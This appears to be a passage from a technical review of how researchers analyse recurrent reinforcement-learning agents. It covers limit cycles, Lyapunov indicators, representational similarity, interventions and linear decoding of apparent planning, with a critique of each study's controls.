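Li and colleagues treat the environment's state $s$ and the network's hidden state $h$ as one joint state, $x = (s, h)$. On most steps, the observation changes $h$ and the agent's action changes $s$. When an episode ends, the environment jumps back to its start while $h$ carries over. A system that combines ordinary motion with such jumps is a hybrid dynamical system. If $D$ is the set of environment states that end an episode, $G$ is the environment's update and $f$ is the network's, then

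$$x_{t+1} = \begin{cases} \big(G(s_t, a_t),\; f(h_t, o_t)\big) & \text{if } s_t \notin D,\\ \big(s_{\text{start}},\; h_t\big) & \text{if } s_t \in D. \end{cases}$$

Suppose the agent has learned a 12-step route through a maze and walks it in every episode. The resets make $s$ repeat, but $h$ could keep drifting or encode the number of episodes so far. If $h$ also returns to the same value each time, it no longer encodes whether the agent is on its tenth run or its eleventh.

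Li and colleagues looked for such repetition in ungated recurrent networks, GRUs and Mamba, a newer design whose input controls how fast its memory decays. The agents either navigated random 10-by-10 mazes, seeing only the 3-by-3 block of cells around them, or played Procgen, a collection of arcade-style games with randomly generated levels, seeing the screen as an image. Some agents were trained with PPO and others with evolution strategies, which try random changes to the weights and move towards those that score well, without computing gradients through the network.

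Training followed the usual meta-reinforcement learning setup, but in the mazes the score depended only on the path length in the final episode, so exploring early was advantageous. The training pseudocode keeps the memory after a success but clears it after a timeout.

After a few episodes, the agents settled into a repeated route and their hidden states traced closed loops. Li and colleagues show examples from eight Procgen games, covering all three architectures and both training methods. The gap between the start and end of a loop was around $10^{-5}$ in the full hidden space, so the loops are not an artefact of plotting two principal components. Loops from different architectures on the same level also looked similar, perhaps only because similar routes produce similar observations.

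### Whether small disturbances shrink

A limit cycle has to draw the state back after a small disturbance. To test this, Li and colleagues ran pairs of simulations that started a tiny distance apart and tracked the distance $\delta$ between them. Their finite-time Lyapunov indicator is the average logarithmic growth of this distance over $K$ steps:

$$\lambda = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\ln\frac{\delta_{t+k+1}}{\delta_{t+k}} = \frac{1}{K}\ln\frac{\delta_{t+K}}{\delta_t}.$$

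They divide by $K - 1$ instead of $K$, which makes almost no difference at their horizon of 1,000 steps. If a disturbance of 0.001 shrinks to 0.00001 in 100 steps, the indicator is $\ln(0.01)/100$, or −0.046, so the disturbance shrinks by about 4.5% per step. If it grows to 0.1 instead, the indicator is +0.046.

They report the indicator for GRUs on mazes, GRUs on the Procgen game Jumper, and Mamba on Jumper. In all three cases, its values were concentrated below zero for trained agents and were above zero for randomly initialised networks.

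The indicator's sign is more informative than its size, because it depends only on the first and last distances. Suppose a disturbance of 0.0001 grows to 1 and can grow no further. After 1,000 steps the indicator is 0.009, whether the growth took 50 steps or 900. Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this saturation by rescaling their disturbances every ten steps.

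The evidence for a limit cycle is a closed loop together with shrinking disturbances. A negative sign alone isn't enough, since a stable fixed point gives one too. Li and colleagues also added larger random disturbances to the hidden state, and in most mazes and games it soon returned to its loop. Recovery took much longer in Bossfight and Bigfish, where the agent must react to moving enemies or fish and the observations repeat less exactly from one episode to the next.

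### Why random networks might diverge

The positive sign for random networks is surprising because the untrained GRUs of Hennig and colleagues quickly settled at a fixed point. Li and colleagues don't state how they initialised their random networks, and the sign for a network on its own depends heavily on the initialisation.

Fioratti, Marcaccioli and Casola (2026), in *A Random-Matrix Criterion for Initializing Gated Recurrent Neural Networks*, measured this dependence in GRUs and LSTMs without input. They define the gain as the standard deviation of the recurrent weights multiplied by the square root of the number of units. With all biases at zero, the state settles at the origin if the gain is below 2, and becomes chaotic above it. Random biases in the gates lower this threshold. For a GRU the critical gain is

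$$g_c = \big\langle \sigma(b)^2 \big\rangle^{-1/2},$$

where the average is over the reset-gate biases $b$. If those biases are symmetric around zero, the average of $\sigma(b)^2$ cannot exceed one half, so the threshold never falls below about 1.41.

PyTorch's default recurrent weights are uniform between $\pm 1/\sqrt{N}$ for $N$ units, which corresponds to a gain of only 0.58. A GRU with these weights is far from chaotic when it runs alone. Other initialisations can produce chaos. Can and colleagues found that the reset gate can make a chaotic attractor appear abruptly in random GRUs. *A recurrent neural network without chaos* (2016) describes a two-unit LSTM with no input in which changes of at most $10^{-7}$ to the starting state eventually lead to widely different trajectories.

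The random networks may also have diverged because of their actions. If a tiny change in the hidden state changes one move, the two copies of the agent enter different cells, see different walls and separate further. An untrained agent often has nearly equal preferences among its actions, so a small disturbance can easily change its choice. If the two simulations sampled their actions independently, they would separate even without a disturbance.

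This explanation seems especially likely for Mamba. Its standard design multiplies each element of the old state by a factor between 0 and 1 at every step, so a disturbance to the memory dies away under identical inputs, both before and after training. If Li and colleagues used that design, their untrained Mamba agent could diverge only because its inputs changed.

The comparison is good evidence that trained agents behave more consistently in their environments, but weak evidence that training made the recurrent update itself contract. Replaying the same observations through both copies would separate the network's effect from the environment's. Repeating the random control at several gains, including the gain at the start of training, would also help.

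### Repeated observations produce repeated states

Li and colleagues attribute the loops to periodic input. Once the agent has found a route, the resets make it see nearly the same sequence of observations in every episode. If the network reduces the distance between any two hidden states by at least a constant factor per step, this repeated input forces the hidden state onto a loop.

The proof follows the state through one whole period of $T$ steps. Let $S(h)$ be the state that results from starting at $h$ and applying the $T$ observations in order. If each step multiplies distances by at most $c < 1$, then

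$$\lVert S(h) - S(h') \rVert \le c^T \lVert h - h' \rVert.$$

Banach's fixed-point theorem then guarantees exactly one state $h^*$ with $S(h^*) = h^*$ in the region where this holds, provided the state never leaves the region. Starting from $h^*$, the network returns to it after every period, and every other trajectory in the region converges to the same loop. With $c = 0.9$ and a 20-step route, 12% of a disturbance remains after one episode and 1.5% after two.

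The theorem doesn't require training, so if an untrained GRU whose activity fades received a route's observations repeatedly, its hidden state would also trace a closed loop. A constant input has period 1, so the theorem also predicts that the state would settle to a fixed point if the observation were frozen. The loop is therefore compatible with a fixed-point analysis that finds no cycle in the network.

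To check that a trained network contracts, Li and colleagues computed the eigenvalues of a local Jacobian at 50 successive points on one maze agent's loop. All had negative real parts. They describe the agent as a GRU, but the equation they give is $\dot h \approx \tanh(Wh + b) - h$, which has no gates and ignores the input. The calculation also treats each point separately, although a disturbance passes through all the steps in turn. For example, suppose a network alternates between the Jacobians

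$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 2 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0 \\ 2 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Each matrix has only the eigenvalue 0.5, yet a disturbance can grow by a factor of about 4.5 over two steps. A better check would be to multiply the stepwise Jacobians around the whole loop and confirm that every eigenvalue of the product has magnitude below 1. The finite-time indicator tests much the same thing by simulation, so it is the stronger of the two pieces of evidence.

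### A filter for cycles that reproduce their own actions

Since a repeated input can produce a loop in almost any network with fading memory, Li and colleagues also required the loop to reproduce the agent's actions. They recorded one period of an agent's observations and actions, then started the network from 100,000 random hidden states. They replayed the observations repeatedly for 1,000 steps, discarded states that hadn't reached a closed loop, and accepted only loops in which the network's preferred action matched the recorded one at every step.

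Many stable loops failed the filter because, in the real environment, the agent's actions would have led somewhere else and changed the observations that sustained the loop. The filter rules out loops that exist only because the experimenter keeps supplying the input. A loop that passes can sustain itself, but only through the environment and its resets.

Li and colleagues also report that no loop passed in random networks and take this as evidence that the cycles are learned. But random networks would fail the filter whatever their dynamics, because they haven't learned the route. With four possible moves, independent guesses would match a ten-step route about once in a million attempts. Any competent agent that repeats a route while its hidden state repeats will pass, even if its hidden state would settle to a constant value once the observations stopped changing.

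The failed loops are also direct evidence of lasting memory. If the network contracted everywhere, all 100,000 starting states would have ended on the same loop. Instead, they reached many different loops under identical observations, so the network retained some information from its starting state for at least 1,000 steps. This holds whether or not the loops are limit cycles. It would be useful to know what distinguishes the loops, for instance whether each one corresponds to a different route.

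### The centre of a cycle and the route

Li and colleagues next asked whether similar routes have similar cycles. They collected 20,000 cycles for each task setting and represented each cycle by its centroid, the average hidden state over one period. They turned each corresponding route into a map whose values are highest on the path and fall off linearly with distance from it. Then they reduced the dimensionality of both datasets with PCA and compared them with CCA.

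The first ten canonical correlations were all above 0.7 in mazes and Procgen games, with both training methods, and with GRUs and Mamba. Changing the map's falloff width or distance measure made little difference. Li and colleagues interpret these correlations as a structural match between neural cycles and behaviour.

CCA is itself a linear readout, so the result doesn't independently support a linear decoder. It shows that at least ten weighted sums of the centroid each correlate above 0.7 with some weighted sum of the route map. A correlation of 0.7 corresponds to 49% of the variance. The analysis also ignores the cycling, because the centroid discards the order of the states and the map is the same whether a path is walked forwards or backwards. An agent that stored each route at a fixed point could produce the same correlations.

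CCA can stretch the directions of both data sets, so it doesn't establish that distances match. Li and colleagues tested this separately by correlating the distances between centroids with the distances between route maps. The correlations were 0.95 for Mamba in mazes, 0.85 for Mamba in Jumper and 0.75 for a GRU in Jumper. These correlations support a shared geometry more directly than CCA does, but they also need an untrained control that sees the same observations.

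They ran a different random control. For each recorded action, they drew a random hidden vector and adjusted it so that the output layer chose that action. They then averaged these vectors over the route and repeated the CCA on 10,000 examples. The correlations collapsed after the third dimension.

That collapse may follow almost entirely from how the control was built. Averaging the vectors removes most of the noise and leaves mainly the fraction of steps spent on each of the four moves. These fractions add up to 1, so only three can vary independently. The control shows that matching actions alone can't account for ten strong correlations, but it has no recurrent dynamics and receives no observations.

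A random GRU given the same observations would be a much harder test. Its average state would reflect the average view along the route, including which walls the agent passed, and this might predict many features of the path. If its correlations also stayed high for ten dimensions, we could infer little about learning from the trained agents' result.

### Putting a learned route into a new episode

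In the most convincing experiment, Li and colleagues changed the agent's initial hidden state and measured the effect on its behaviour. A GRU agent that started in a maze with an empty hidden state typically took about 250 steps to settle on a good route. When it started with the hidden state from a cycle it had already settled into, it typically took about 50.

To find out which part of the state mattered, they converted it to CCA coordinates, replaced some of them with random values and converted it back. When they kept the directions most correlated with the route and randomised the rest, the typical time stayed at about 50 steps. When they randomised only the most correlated directions, the typical time went back up to about 250.

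The agent clearly uses the information in those directions, which is a much stronger result than showing that the route is decodable. Allchin's edits along single decoded directions had much less consistent effects. Li and colleagues replaced the values along several directions at once with values from a real state of the same agent, which probably made the edited state more natural and the intervention more effective.

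The comparison between directions isn't completely fair, because CCA rescales its coordinates and noise of the same size can move the hidden state further along one direction than another. Matching the size of the change in the original hidden space would remove this problem. But when the agent lost the most correlated directions, it took about as long as an agent starting afresh, as one would expect if it had lost its information about the route but could still search for it.

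The experiment injects one state at the start of an episode, so it doesn't test whether the route has to be stored as a cycle. A route stored at a fixed point could have helped just as much. The result is therefore evidence that the linear directions found by CCA have a causal role, while the closed loops and their recovery are the evidence for cycles.

### A cycle in a walking robot

In walking, the rhythm comes from the task itself instead of from episode resets. Rush, Heckman and colleagues (2024), in *Neural dynamics of robust legged robots*, used PPO to train a simulated four-legged robot with a 128-cell LSTM. While it walked, the recurrent state traced a loop about twice a second, and the loop was larger at higher speeds.

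They disturbed the state at different moments in the gait. A nudge along the direction of motion permanently shifted the robot's gait ahead of or behind its original schedule, while a nudge across the direction of motion died away. This is expected of a limit cycle without an external clock, because nothing restores the original timing, and the largest long-run growth rate of small disturbances is therefore zero rather than negative. In the mazes, the route takes a whole number of steps and restarts from a fixed cell at each reset, so small timing shifts cannot build up.

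The robot's loop seems to depend heavily on its body. In an earlier study of similar controllers, *A Population-Level Analysis of Neural Dynamics in Robust Legged Robots*, Rush, Heckman and colleagues (2023) set the sensory input to zero and searched for fixed points. Their more robust network had two stable points with a saddle between them, all near the centre of the walking loop, and its state spiralled towards the stable points. In the 2024 robot, Rush and colleagues held every recurrent unit at its average over the gait cycle, which removed the loop from memory. The robot still walked, at 1.6 metres per second instead of 2.0, because the network could still react to each new observation.

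Memory mattered much more when the robot had to recover its balance. It normally survived a sideways push of 3.5 times its body weight if the push came at the start of a gait cycle. Holding seven of the 128 memory cells at their average values cut its recovery rate from 100% to 3%. The walking loop, the most visible structure in the hidden state, was therefore not essential for walking. Recovery from the push depended on a few units that a plot of the loop wouldn't single out.

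Rhythmic behaviour doesn't guarantee a stable cycle. Young and Pugeault disturbed the physical state of trained agents in several continuous-control tasks and measured how fast the disturbances grew. In the walking and running tasks, all three training algorithms they tested produced agents with positive growth rates, whereas the same bodies without control had a rate of zero. In one walker, changing the initial torso angle by 0.0005 degrees led to clearly different rewards after about 50 steps. Two of the algorithms, SAC and TD3, trained policies without memory, so the divergence didn't require a recurrent network.

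Li and colleagues limit their claim to episodic tasks and suggest that agents in other settings might rely on fixed points or chaotic attractors. A plot alone is not enough to distinguish chaos from a limit cycle. After a small push, the legged robot's recurrent state returned to its usual loop within one or two gait cycles, but a chaotic gait confined to a narrow band could look the same when plotted in two principal components. Applying tiny disturbances repeatedly, rescaled as Young and Pugeault did, would show whether nearby gaits stay together or drift apart within that band.

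## Representational similarity in trained agents

In *Deep Neuroethology of a Virtual Rodent*, Merel, Aldarondo and colleagues (2019) used RSA to measure whether running and jumping produce similar hidden states in a simulated rat's controller. Loops and growth rates describe how a walking controller's hidden state moves, but they don't measure this similarity. The researchers also analysed the dynamics of the same networks and disabled some of their units, so several methods can be compared on one agent.

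### Behaviours and forces in a virtual rodent

The rat's body has 38 controllable degrees of freedom. The agent sees through a camera on its head and senses its joint angles, joint velocities and paw contacts, among other things. One network learned four tasks: jumping over gaps in a corridor, collecting orbs in a maze, climbing out of a hilly bowl, and "two-tap", in which the rat touches an orb with a forepaw and then again 800 ± 100 milliseconds later. No signal indicated the current task, so the agent had to recognise it from the camera images.

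The recurrent layers are 128-unit LSTMs. The first layer, called the core, is trained only on errors in the value estimate. Its output goes to a policy module of one to three more LSTM layers, which also receives input directly from the body senses and chooses the actions.

Merel and colleagues described every time step of continuous behaviour with eight sets of features, such as joint angles, actuator forces, and movement patterns on faster or slower timescales. To divide the behaviour into conditions, they used k-means to group the time steps into 50 clusters, separately for each feature set. They then averaged each layer's activity within each cluster and used linear CKA to compare the 50 activity patterns with the features.

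The policy layers matched fast movements best. The core matched movement less closely, and matched slow features better than fast ones. In networks with three policy layers, the first layer matched slow features more closely and the last matched fast ones more closely. All layers resembled posture and behaviour more than actuator forces. Merel and colleagues suggest that a representation of behaviour helps the network choose actions from moment to moment. Even the last policy layer did not strongly match forces or the details of movement.

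The inputs could explain much of why the policy layers' representations resemble posture more than forces. These layers receive joint angles and velocities directly, whereas actuator forces are not among the listed inputs. An untrained network's representations would therefore probably also resemble posture more than forces, but Merel and colleagues do not report a comparison with one.

The clustering may also favour slow features. Each feature set has its own 50 clusters, so the scores for behaviours and forces come from different groupings of the time steps. A cluster of slow behaviour contains long unbroken stretches in which the hidden state also changes little, whereas a cluster of similar forces can contain brief moments from many different movements, and averaging over these removes much of the variation in the hidden state. Scoring both feature sets on the same clusters would make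 the comparison fairer.

Even the number of features affects the score. If $p$ units and $q$ features contained only independent noise over $n$ clusters, the expected CKA would be roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{p\,q}{(n+p)(n+q)}}.$$

For 128 units and 50 clusters, the estimated chance level is about 0.63 with the 60 behavioural features and 0.56 with 38 forces, one for each degree of freedom. The actual chance levels will differ because real features are correlated, and shuffling the clusters would give them.

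Merel and colleagues say that the strength of a match directly reflects how well a linear decoder could distinguish the conditions. This is true of distances whitened by the noise, but not of plain CKA, in which high-variance directions dominate. A linear decoder could probably have recovered the motor commands from the last policy layer, because that layer's output determines them. The CKA scores therefore support the claim that forces account for little of the geometry, but not the claim that the network lacks information about forces.

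### The same behaviour in different tasks

The rat runs in several of the tasks, so its network could represent running the same way in all of them or differently in each. Merel and colleagues compared tasks in pairs, using only the behaviour clusters that occurred in both. The geometry of the policy layers was fairly similar across tasks, especially for fast features, while the geometry of the core varied more. Networks with a single policy layer had more similar geometry across tasks than deeper networks, which Merel and colleagues attribute to the single-layer networks' lower capacity.

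Since rotations leave CKA unchanged, two tasks could have a high CKA score even if they used unrelated directions for the same behaviours. A linear decoder fitted in one task and tested in the other would show whether the directions are shared. Merel and colleagues also lined up the activity of individual units over a running stride and found that the units of the last policy layer peaked in much the same order in every task, which supports reuse of the same units.

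A low score for the core is also hard to interpret, because the tasks look different through the camera. The core may have learned a separate strategy for each task, as Merel and colleagues believe, or its activity may only reflect differences in the images. A decoder trained to identify the current task would probably succeed in either case. It might also succeed on the policy layers, since tasks that overlap in a two-dimensional plot can still differ along a direction with little variance.

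### Rotations and disabled units

During the two-tap task, units peaked at different moments, and together their peaks covered the whole interval between the taps. This sequence makes elapsed time easy to decode linearly, so a decoder and a plot of the dynamics would support the same conclusion.

Merel and colleagues summarised the motion with jPCA, a method that looks for rotation within the leading principal components, in this case the first six. It fits the linear model

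$$\dot x = M x, \qquad M^\top = -M.$$

A matrix with this antisymmetry has only imaginary or zero eigenvalues. Each pair $\pm i\omega$ corresponds to a plane in which the state rotates at a frequency of $\omega/2\pi$. These rotations were slower in the core than in the policy layers. In the two-tap task, the fastest rotation in the policy layers followed the phase of running, and the next fastest followed the phase of the two-tap movement. In the core, the fastest rotation coincided with the approach to a reward.

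The model can describe only rotations, so finding them is not evidence against other kinds of motion. Fitting an unrestricted matrix as well would show how much the restriction worsens the fit. The recordings were also made while the body was moving rhythmically and feeding its joint angles back to the network. As with the walking robots in the previous section, the rotation may depend on the body as much as on the recurrent weights. Merel and colleagues did not search for fixed points with the input held constant, so their analysis describes the agent and its environment together.

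The interventions showed clearer differences between the layers. In two trained agents, Merel and colleagues picked the units whose activity changed most during a characteristic movement, such as a spinning jump, and held them at their average values between the taps. Disabling 64 units in the last policy layer disrupted the jump, while disabling units in the core left it intact, although the rat sometimes missed the orb. In the reverse experiment, they overwrote a layer's cell states with the average activity recorded during a spin. This sometimes made the rat spin, and it worked more reliably in layers nearer the output. Overwriting the core's states rarely produced spins but occasionally caused dashes.

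RSA, the rotations and the interventions all suggest that the core handles context and the policy layers handle movement. This agreement is reassuring but expected, because the core learns only from value errors and the policy layers drive the body. Merel and colleagues treat the agreement partly as a check that neuroscientific methods recover a known design. The interventions add evidence that the movement-related activity affects behaviour, though disabling equally many randomly chosen units would have shown whether the effect was specific to the selected ones.

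### One grid cell under two key mappings

In *Learning to Abstract Visuomotor Mappings using Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Velazquez-Vargas, Christian and colleagues (2024) studied a task in which the same place can require different actions. An LSTM agent moves a cursor across a 9-by-9 grid with three keys, which move it diagonally up and left, diagonally down and left, or right. Two mappings assign these moves to the keys differently. One agent receives its location, its target and a context cue that identifies the mapping, while the other receives only its location and target. The researchers trained both with an actor-critic method, which they obtained by restricting the settings of PPO. The agent with the cue earned more reward.

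Velazquez-Vargas and colleagues averaged the hidden states for each grid cell over 10,000 test episodes, separately for mapping A and mapping B, and then correlated the two averages across units. They also did this by time step instead of by cell. This is simpler than full RSA because it compares one pair of states at a time rather than two tables of distances.

With the cue, the correlation was low in most cells and about zero in many. It started fairly high at the first time step and fell to about zero by the sixth, near the end of the shortest route, which takes seven moves. Without the cue, the correlation was significantly higher across the grid and declined only slightly over an episode. Velazquez-Vargas and colleagues conclude that the cued agent forms a separate representation of each mapping, while the uncued agent uses one representation for both.

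A linear decoder could contradict the second half of that conclusion. Write the two averages in one cell as $m + d$ and $m - d$, where $m$ is the part they share and $d$ is the part that depends on the mapping. If both parts have a mean of zero across units and are at right angles, the correlation is

$$r = \frac{\lVert m \rVert^2 - \lVert d \rVert^2}{\lVert m \rVert^2 + \lVert d \rVert^2}.$$

If $d$ is a third of the length of $m$, the correlation is 0.8. The decoder could still identify the mapping perfectly, because its accuracy depends on the size of $d$ relative to the spread of individual hidden states. Subtracting each unit's average over all cells and mappings would also help, since a constant pattern of activity raises the correlation in every cell.

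Encoding the mapping would help the uncued agent, because the right key depends on it. At the first time step, the agent's inputs contain no information about the mapping, so the two averages have to be nearly identical. Later, the cursor's movement provides some evidence, but the listed inputs don't include the key the agent has just pressed, so it can infer the mapping only if its choice was predictable from its hidden state. The slight fall in correlation might reflect this inference, or merely the different paths the cursor takes when the agent presses the wrong key. A decoder for the mapping, fitted at each time step with location held constant, could help tell these explanations apart. If its accuracy stayed at chance, the case for a shared representation would be much stronger.

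For the cued agent, a decoder would add almost nothing, because the cue is an input at every step. The gradual separation over six steps is more interesting, but it may not result from training. An untrained LSTM also accumulates a constant input over several steps, and Velazquez-Vargas and colleagues report no untrained control.

They varied the number of mappings, up to ten, and the number of units, from 2 to 512. More units helped the cued agent learn more mappings, up to about five, and had a weaker effect on the uncued agent. They suggest that separate representations explain the cued agent's advantage, but the cue also means that agent doesn't have to identify the mapping, so its better performance doesn't show that separation was responsible.

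### Distances between routes in a GRU agent

Liu and Borisyuk (2024), in *A Role of Environmental Complexity on Representation Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compared distances between states in agents with a GRU. Each agent had 64 recurrent units and learned by PPO to reach an invisible target in a maze. A pink wall sometimes closed a shortcut. The agent saw only the distance and colour of the wall along each of 12 lines of sight.

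Liu and Borisyuk measured the distance between recurrent states on different routes through the same place. They concluded that the population of units encodes the planned route rather than the agent's immediate location. This pattern sharpened during training. Based on tests with altered visual cues, they argued that it did not depend on the pink wall being visible.

The comparison with location shows which variable most strongly affects the distances between hidden states. Position could probably still be decoded, because Liu and Borisyuk also found that individual units responded consistently to particular places early in training. Two routes through the same place can also differ in the agent's heading and recent observations, both of which affect a GRU's hidden state without any planning. Matching episodes by location, heading and recent observations would leave fewer distances to compare,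 but they could more safely be attributed to the route ahead.

### Symmetric states and shared actions

In the key-mapping study, the cue was part of the input, but the training objective can also change which states resemble one another, even when two networks receive the same images and both solve the task. *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL* (Halvagal, Lee and Chung, 2026) compared networks trained by PPO with networks trained by DQN, which learns a value for each action. The networks had two convolutional layers, two fully connected layers and no recurrence, so the study is evidence about what RSA can detect, not about memory.

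The agents navigated a branching labyrinth with many symmetric positions. A symmetry here is a pair of maps, $g_s$ on states and $g_a$ on actions, that preserves both the transition probabilities $P$ and the rewards $r$:

$$P(s, a, s') = P(g_s s, g_a a, g_s s'), \qquad r(s, a) = r(g_s s, g_a a).$$

For example, in a 2-by-2 grid with the goal in the top right corner, a reflection across the diagonal through the goal swaps the top left and bottom right corners and turns "up" into "right". These two corners are equivalent, although their best actions differ.

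Halvagal and colleagues centred the activity patterns for all states and computed the cosine similarity of every pair. In DQN, similarity was high between symmetric states and low between states that merely shared a best action. PPO showed the reverse. They then trained a third algorithm, Deep SARSA, on a smaller labyrinth to test whether the difference came from the objective or from how the algorithms collect data. Deep SARSA learns values, as DQN does, but from its current policy's behaviour, as PPO does. Its similarities followed DQN's pattern, which is good evidence that the objective was responsible.

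A decoder for the best action would probably have missed this difference, because both networks solve the labyrinth and choose their actions from the last shared layer, so the best action should be easy to decode from either. A decoder for value might have caught it, since DQN's value estimates were more accurate than PPO's. Symmetric states in this labyrinth also have equal values, so the similarity scores alone can't distinguish a representation of symmetry from one of value.

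Only 2.4% of all state pairs are symmetric, while 30% share a best action. Halvagal and colleagues rightly infer that symmetry can't explain PPO's high similarity for shared actions, since only 5% of the pairs that share a best action are symmetric. But 62% of the symmetric pairs share a best action, which should have raised PPO's score for symmetric pairs. If similarity depended only on whether two states shared a best action, and averaged zero over all pairs, the symmetric pairs would score about 46% as high as the same-action pairs, but they stayed near the baseline. PPO's geometry must therefore depend on something besides the action, perhaps the agent's location.

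DQN can't have mapped symmetric states to identical patterns either, because 38% of the symmetric pairs need different actions. A smaller difference between the patterns must still determine the action. In the T-Maze, flipping the whole maze exchanges an "up" cue with a "down" cue. A hidden state that was completely invariant to this flip would not encode the cue, but every value estimate before the junction could still be correct. High similarity between "up" and "down" states could therefore mean that the agent no longer stores the cue or that it stores it along a direction with little variance. A decoder for the cue can distinguish these possibilities.

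Low similarity is also ambiguous, because a network can represent a symmetry in an orderly way even when symmetric states have dissimilar patterns. For example, if one state has the pattern (1, 0) and its mirror image has (0, 1), their cosine similarity is 0, but swapping the two units turns one pattern into the other. Halvagal and colleagues propose testing for such a relation by fitting a linear map between the patterns of symmetric states, but leave the test for later work. They also note that their method assumes one state for each observation, which fails in a recurrent agent because the same observation can follow different histories. Researchers would first have to group hidden states by belief or by the relevant part of the history.

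### Controllers compared with monkey motor cortex

RSA and related measures can also compare an agent with an animal, provided that both perform the same behaviour. *A virtual rodent predicts the structure of neural activity across behaviors* (2024) trained a simulated rat to imitate freely moving rats so that its activity could be compared with recordings from their brains. In *Brain-like neural dynamics for behavioral control develop through reinforcement learning*, Codol, Krishna and colleagues used this approach to compare reinforcement learning with supervised learning. They trained recurrent networks by one method or the other to control a biomechanical model of a primate arm, and compared the networks with recordings from the motor cortex of monkeys making the same movements.

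The geometric and dynamical measures gave the same result. Only the networks trained by reinforcement learning matched the monkeys on both, and the match depended on giving the simulated arm realistic biomechanics. In the supervised networks of Maheswaranathan and colleagues, by contrast, the geometry varied with architecture although the dynamics were alike.

The networks also responded differently to disturbances depending on how they were trained. After supervised learning, nearly all eigenvalues at the networks' fixed points were below 1 in magnitude, and disturbances died away. After reinforcement learning, many eigenvalues were close to 1 and the Lyapunov exponents were near zero, so disturbances neither grew nor shrank much. Codol and colleagues call this regime the "edge of chaos" and associate it with greater memory capacity. On decision tasks, Kononov, Maslennikov and colleagues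 also found that the two kinds of training led to different dynamics.

The longer memory could have produced some of the similarity to the brain, since slow signals can look alike even when they are unrelated. The geometric and dynamical scores may therefore agree only because both respond to the same timescale. Shifting the neural recordings in time would test this. Random recurrent networks can start near the edge of chaos, so reinforcement learning might have created the slow directions or merely left them in place while supervised learning removed them. Measuring the Lyapunov exponents before training would help distinguish these two explanations.

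A linear decoder for the arm's movement would probably not have distinguished the networks trained by reinforcement from the supervised ones, because both need information about the arm's position and target to control it. The most useful additional evidence is behavioural, because when the researchers perturbed the movements, the monkeys and the networks trained by reinforcement adapted over the short term in very similar ways, while the supervised networks did not. This result doesn't depend on a choice of similarity measure, but it can't show which feature of the hidden state made the adaptation possible.

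## Linear decoding and interventions in agents that appear to plan

An agent that walks straight to food it cannot see might have compared several routes before setting off, or might be choosing each step from a memory of where the food was. The behaviour looks the same in both cases, so researchers have searched hidden states for plans, mostly with linear decoders. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) counts an agent as planning if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. A decoder can provide evidence for the first condition, but the other two need further evidence, because a decoder can predict the agent's future from a hidden state that contains no comparison between possible futures.

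### Foraging in a large arena

Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, trained agents to survive in ForageWorld, a 96-by-96 grid. Each episode puts the agent at the centre of a new random arena, where it sees only the 9-by-11 block of cells around it. Cows provide food in patches that run out as the agent eats. Lakes provide water, and predators chase the agent. The agent earns the most reward by keeping its health, food, water and energy all above half their maximum, so it has to find several patches and return to them.

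The network is a single GRU layer of 512 units with a policy head and a value head, trained with PPO for 3 billion time steps. A third head predicts the agent's position relative to its starting point, and the training loss includes the squared error of this prediction. Simmons-Edler and colleagues therefore trained the hidden state directly to track position, which they later decoded from it.

The trained agents explored a new arena in widening loops and then moved more directly between known patches. In a regression on 7,978 choices by five agents, the agents preferred recently visited patches and patches where they had seen more cows. Replacing the GRU with a feedforward network greatly reduced performance. These results are good evidence that the agents remember patches, but a rule such as "return to the last good patch" could produce similar preferences.

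To look for planning in the hidden state, Simmons-Edler and colleagues fitted a separate ridge decoder for each offset $k$ into the past or future:

$$\hat p_{t+k} = A_k h_t + b_k.$$

Here $p$ is the agent's position relative to its starting point, and $A_k$ is a 2 × 512 matrix. They fitted each decoder on the first 75% of every episode and tested it on the last 25%. One decoder worked across many arenas, and its error stayed below the baseline for offsets of up to 50 to 100 steps in both directions. In a later article, also titled *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) call the prediction of future positions "a strong indicator of planning".

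They also write that it is hard to tell planning from a simple heuristic by behaviour alone. But the decoder has the same problem. Its targets are the places the agent later went, so decoding will succeed for any heuristic that makes the agent's path predictable from its hidden state.

### What else predicts a future position

The baseline was the agent's average displacement per time step. It accounts for how far the agent usually travels, which matters because any prediction of the next few positions will be close if the agent moves slowly. It doesn't account for the direction the agent is already moving.

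Suppose an agent never plans but tends to keep going the same way, so that its movements along one axis have a correlation of $\rho^j$ at steps $j$ apart. The fraction of the variance in its displacement over the next $k$ steps that its current movement explains is

$$R^2_k = \frac{\left(\rho\,\dfrac{1-\rho^k}{1-\rho}\right)^2}{k + 2\sum_{j=1}^{k-1}(k-j)\rho^j}.$$

With $\rho = 0.95$ this is 0.25 at 50 steps and 0.11 at 100. Predicting from only the agent's position and current movement would then give an error 13% lower at 50 steps, and 6% lower at 100, than guessing that the agent would stay put. The values are the same for past positions, so persistence alone would let a decoder recover positions about equally far into the past and the future.

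Position itself also helps. An agent near the eastern edge can only go back west, and these agents tended to loop back towards their starting point. They also slept for about a quarter of all steps, during which their position could not change. A fairer baseline would be

$$\hat p_{t+k} = C_k\, p_t + D_k\,(p_t - p_{t-1}) + e_k,$$

preferably with the current observation as a further input, because a cow in view explains the next few steps. The question would then be how much the hidden state adds. Simmons-Edler and colleagues report no such comparison.

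Two of their other results fit the simpler explanation. First, decoders for egocentric position, measured relative to the agent's own body, stayed at chance. If the hidden state contained a route to the next patch, one might expect to be able to decode the agent's future displacement from it. But a linear decoder could also fail because the route is stored in compass directions. Converting "ten cells north" to "ten cells ahead" depends on which way the agent is facing, and a weighted sum can't perform that conversion. Decoding displacement in fixed compass directions would avoid the problem.

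Without the position-prediction loss, decoding fell to chance for both past and future positions, but the agents' movement patterns barely changed. Survival fell in large arenas but not in small ones. The agents could therefore produce much the same apparently planned movements without a linearly decodable future position. The simplest explanation is that the extra loss made the hidden states encode the present position linearly, and the decoders predicted nearby past and future positions from it.

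Simmons-Edler and colleagues infer that PPO's objective alone did not lead the network to encode position. The test does not fully support this inference, because the network could have stored position nonlinearly or stored the direction to each patch instead.

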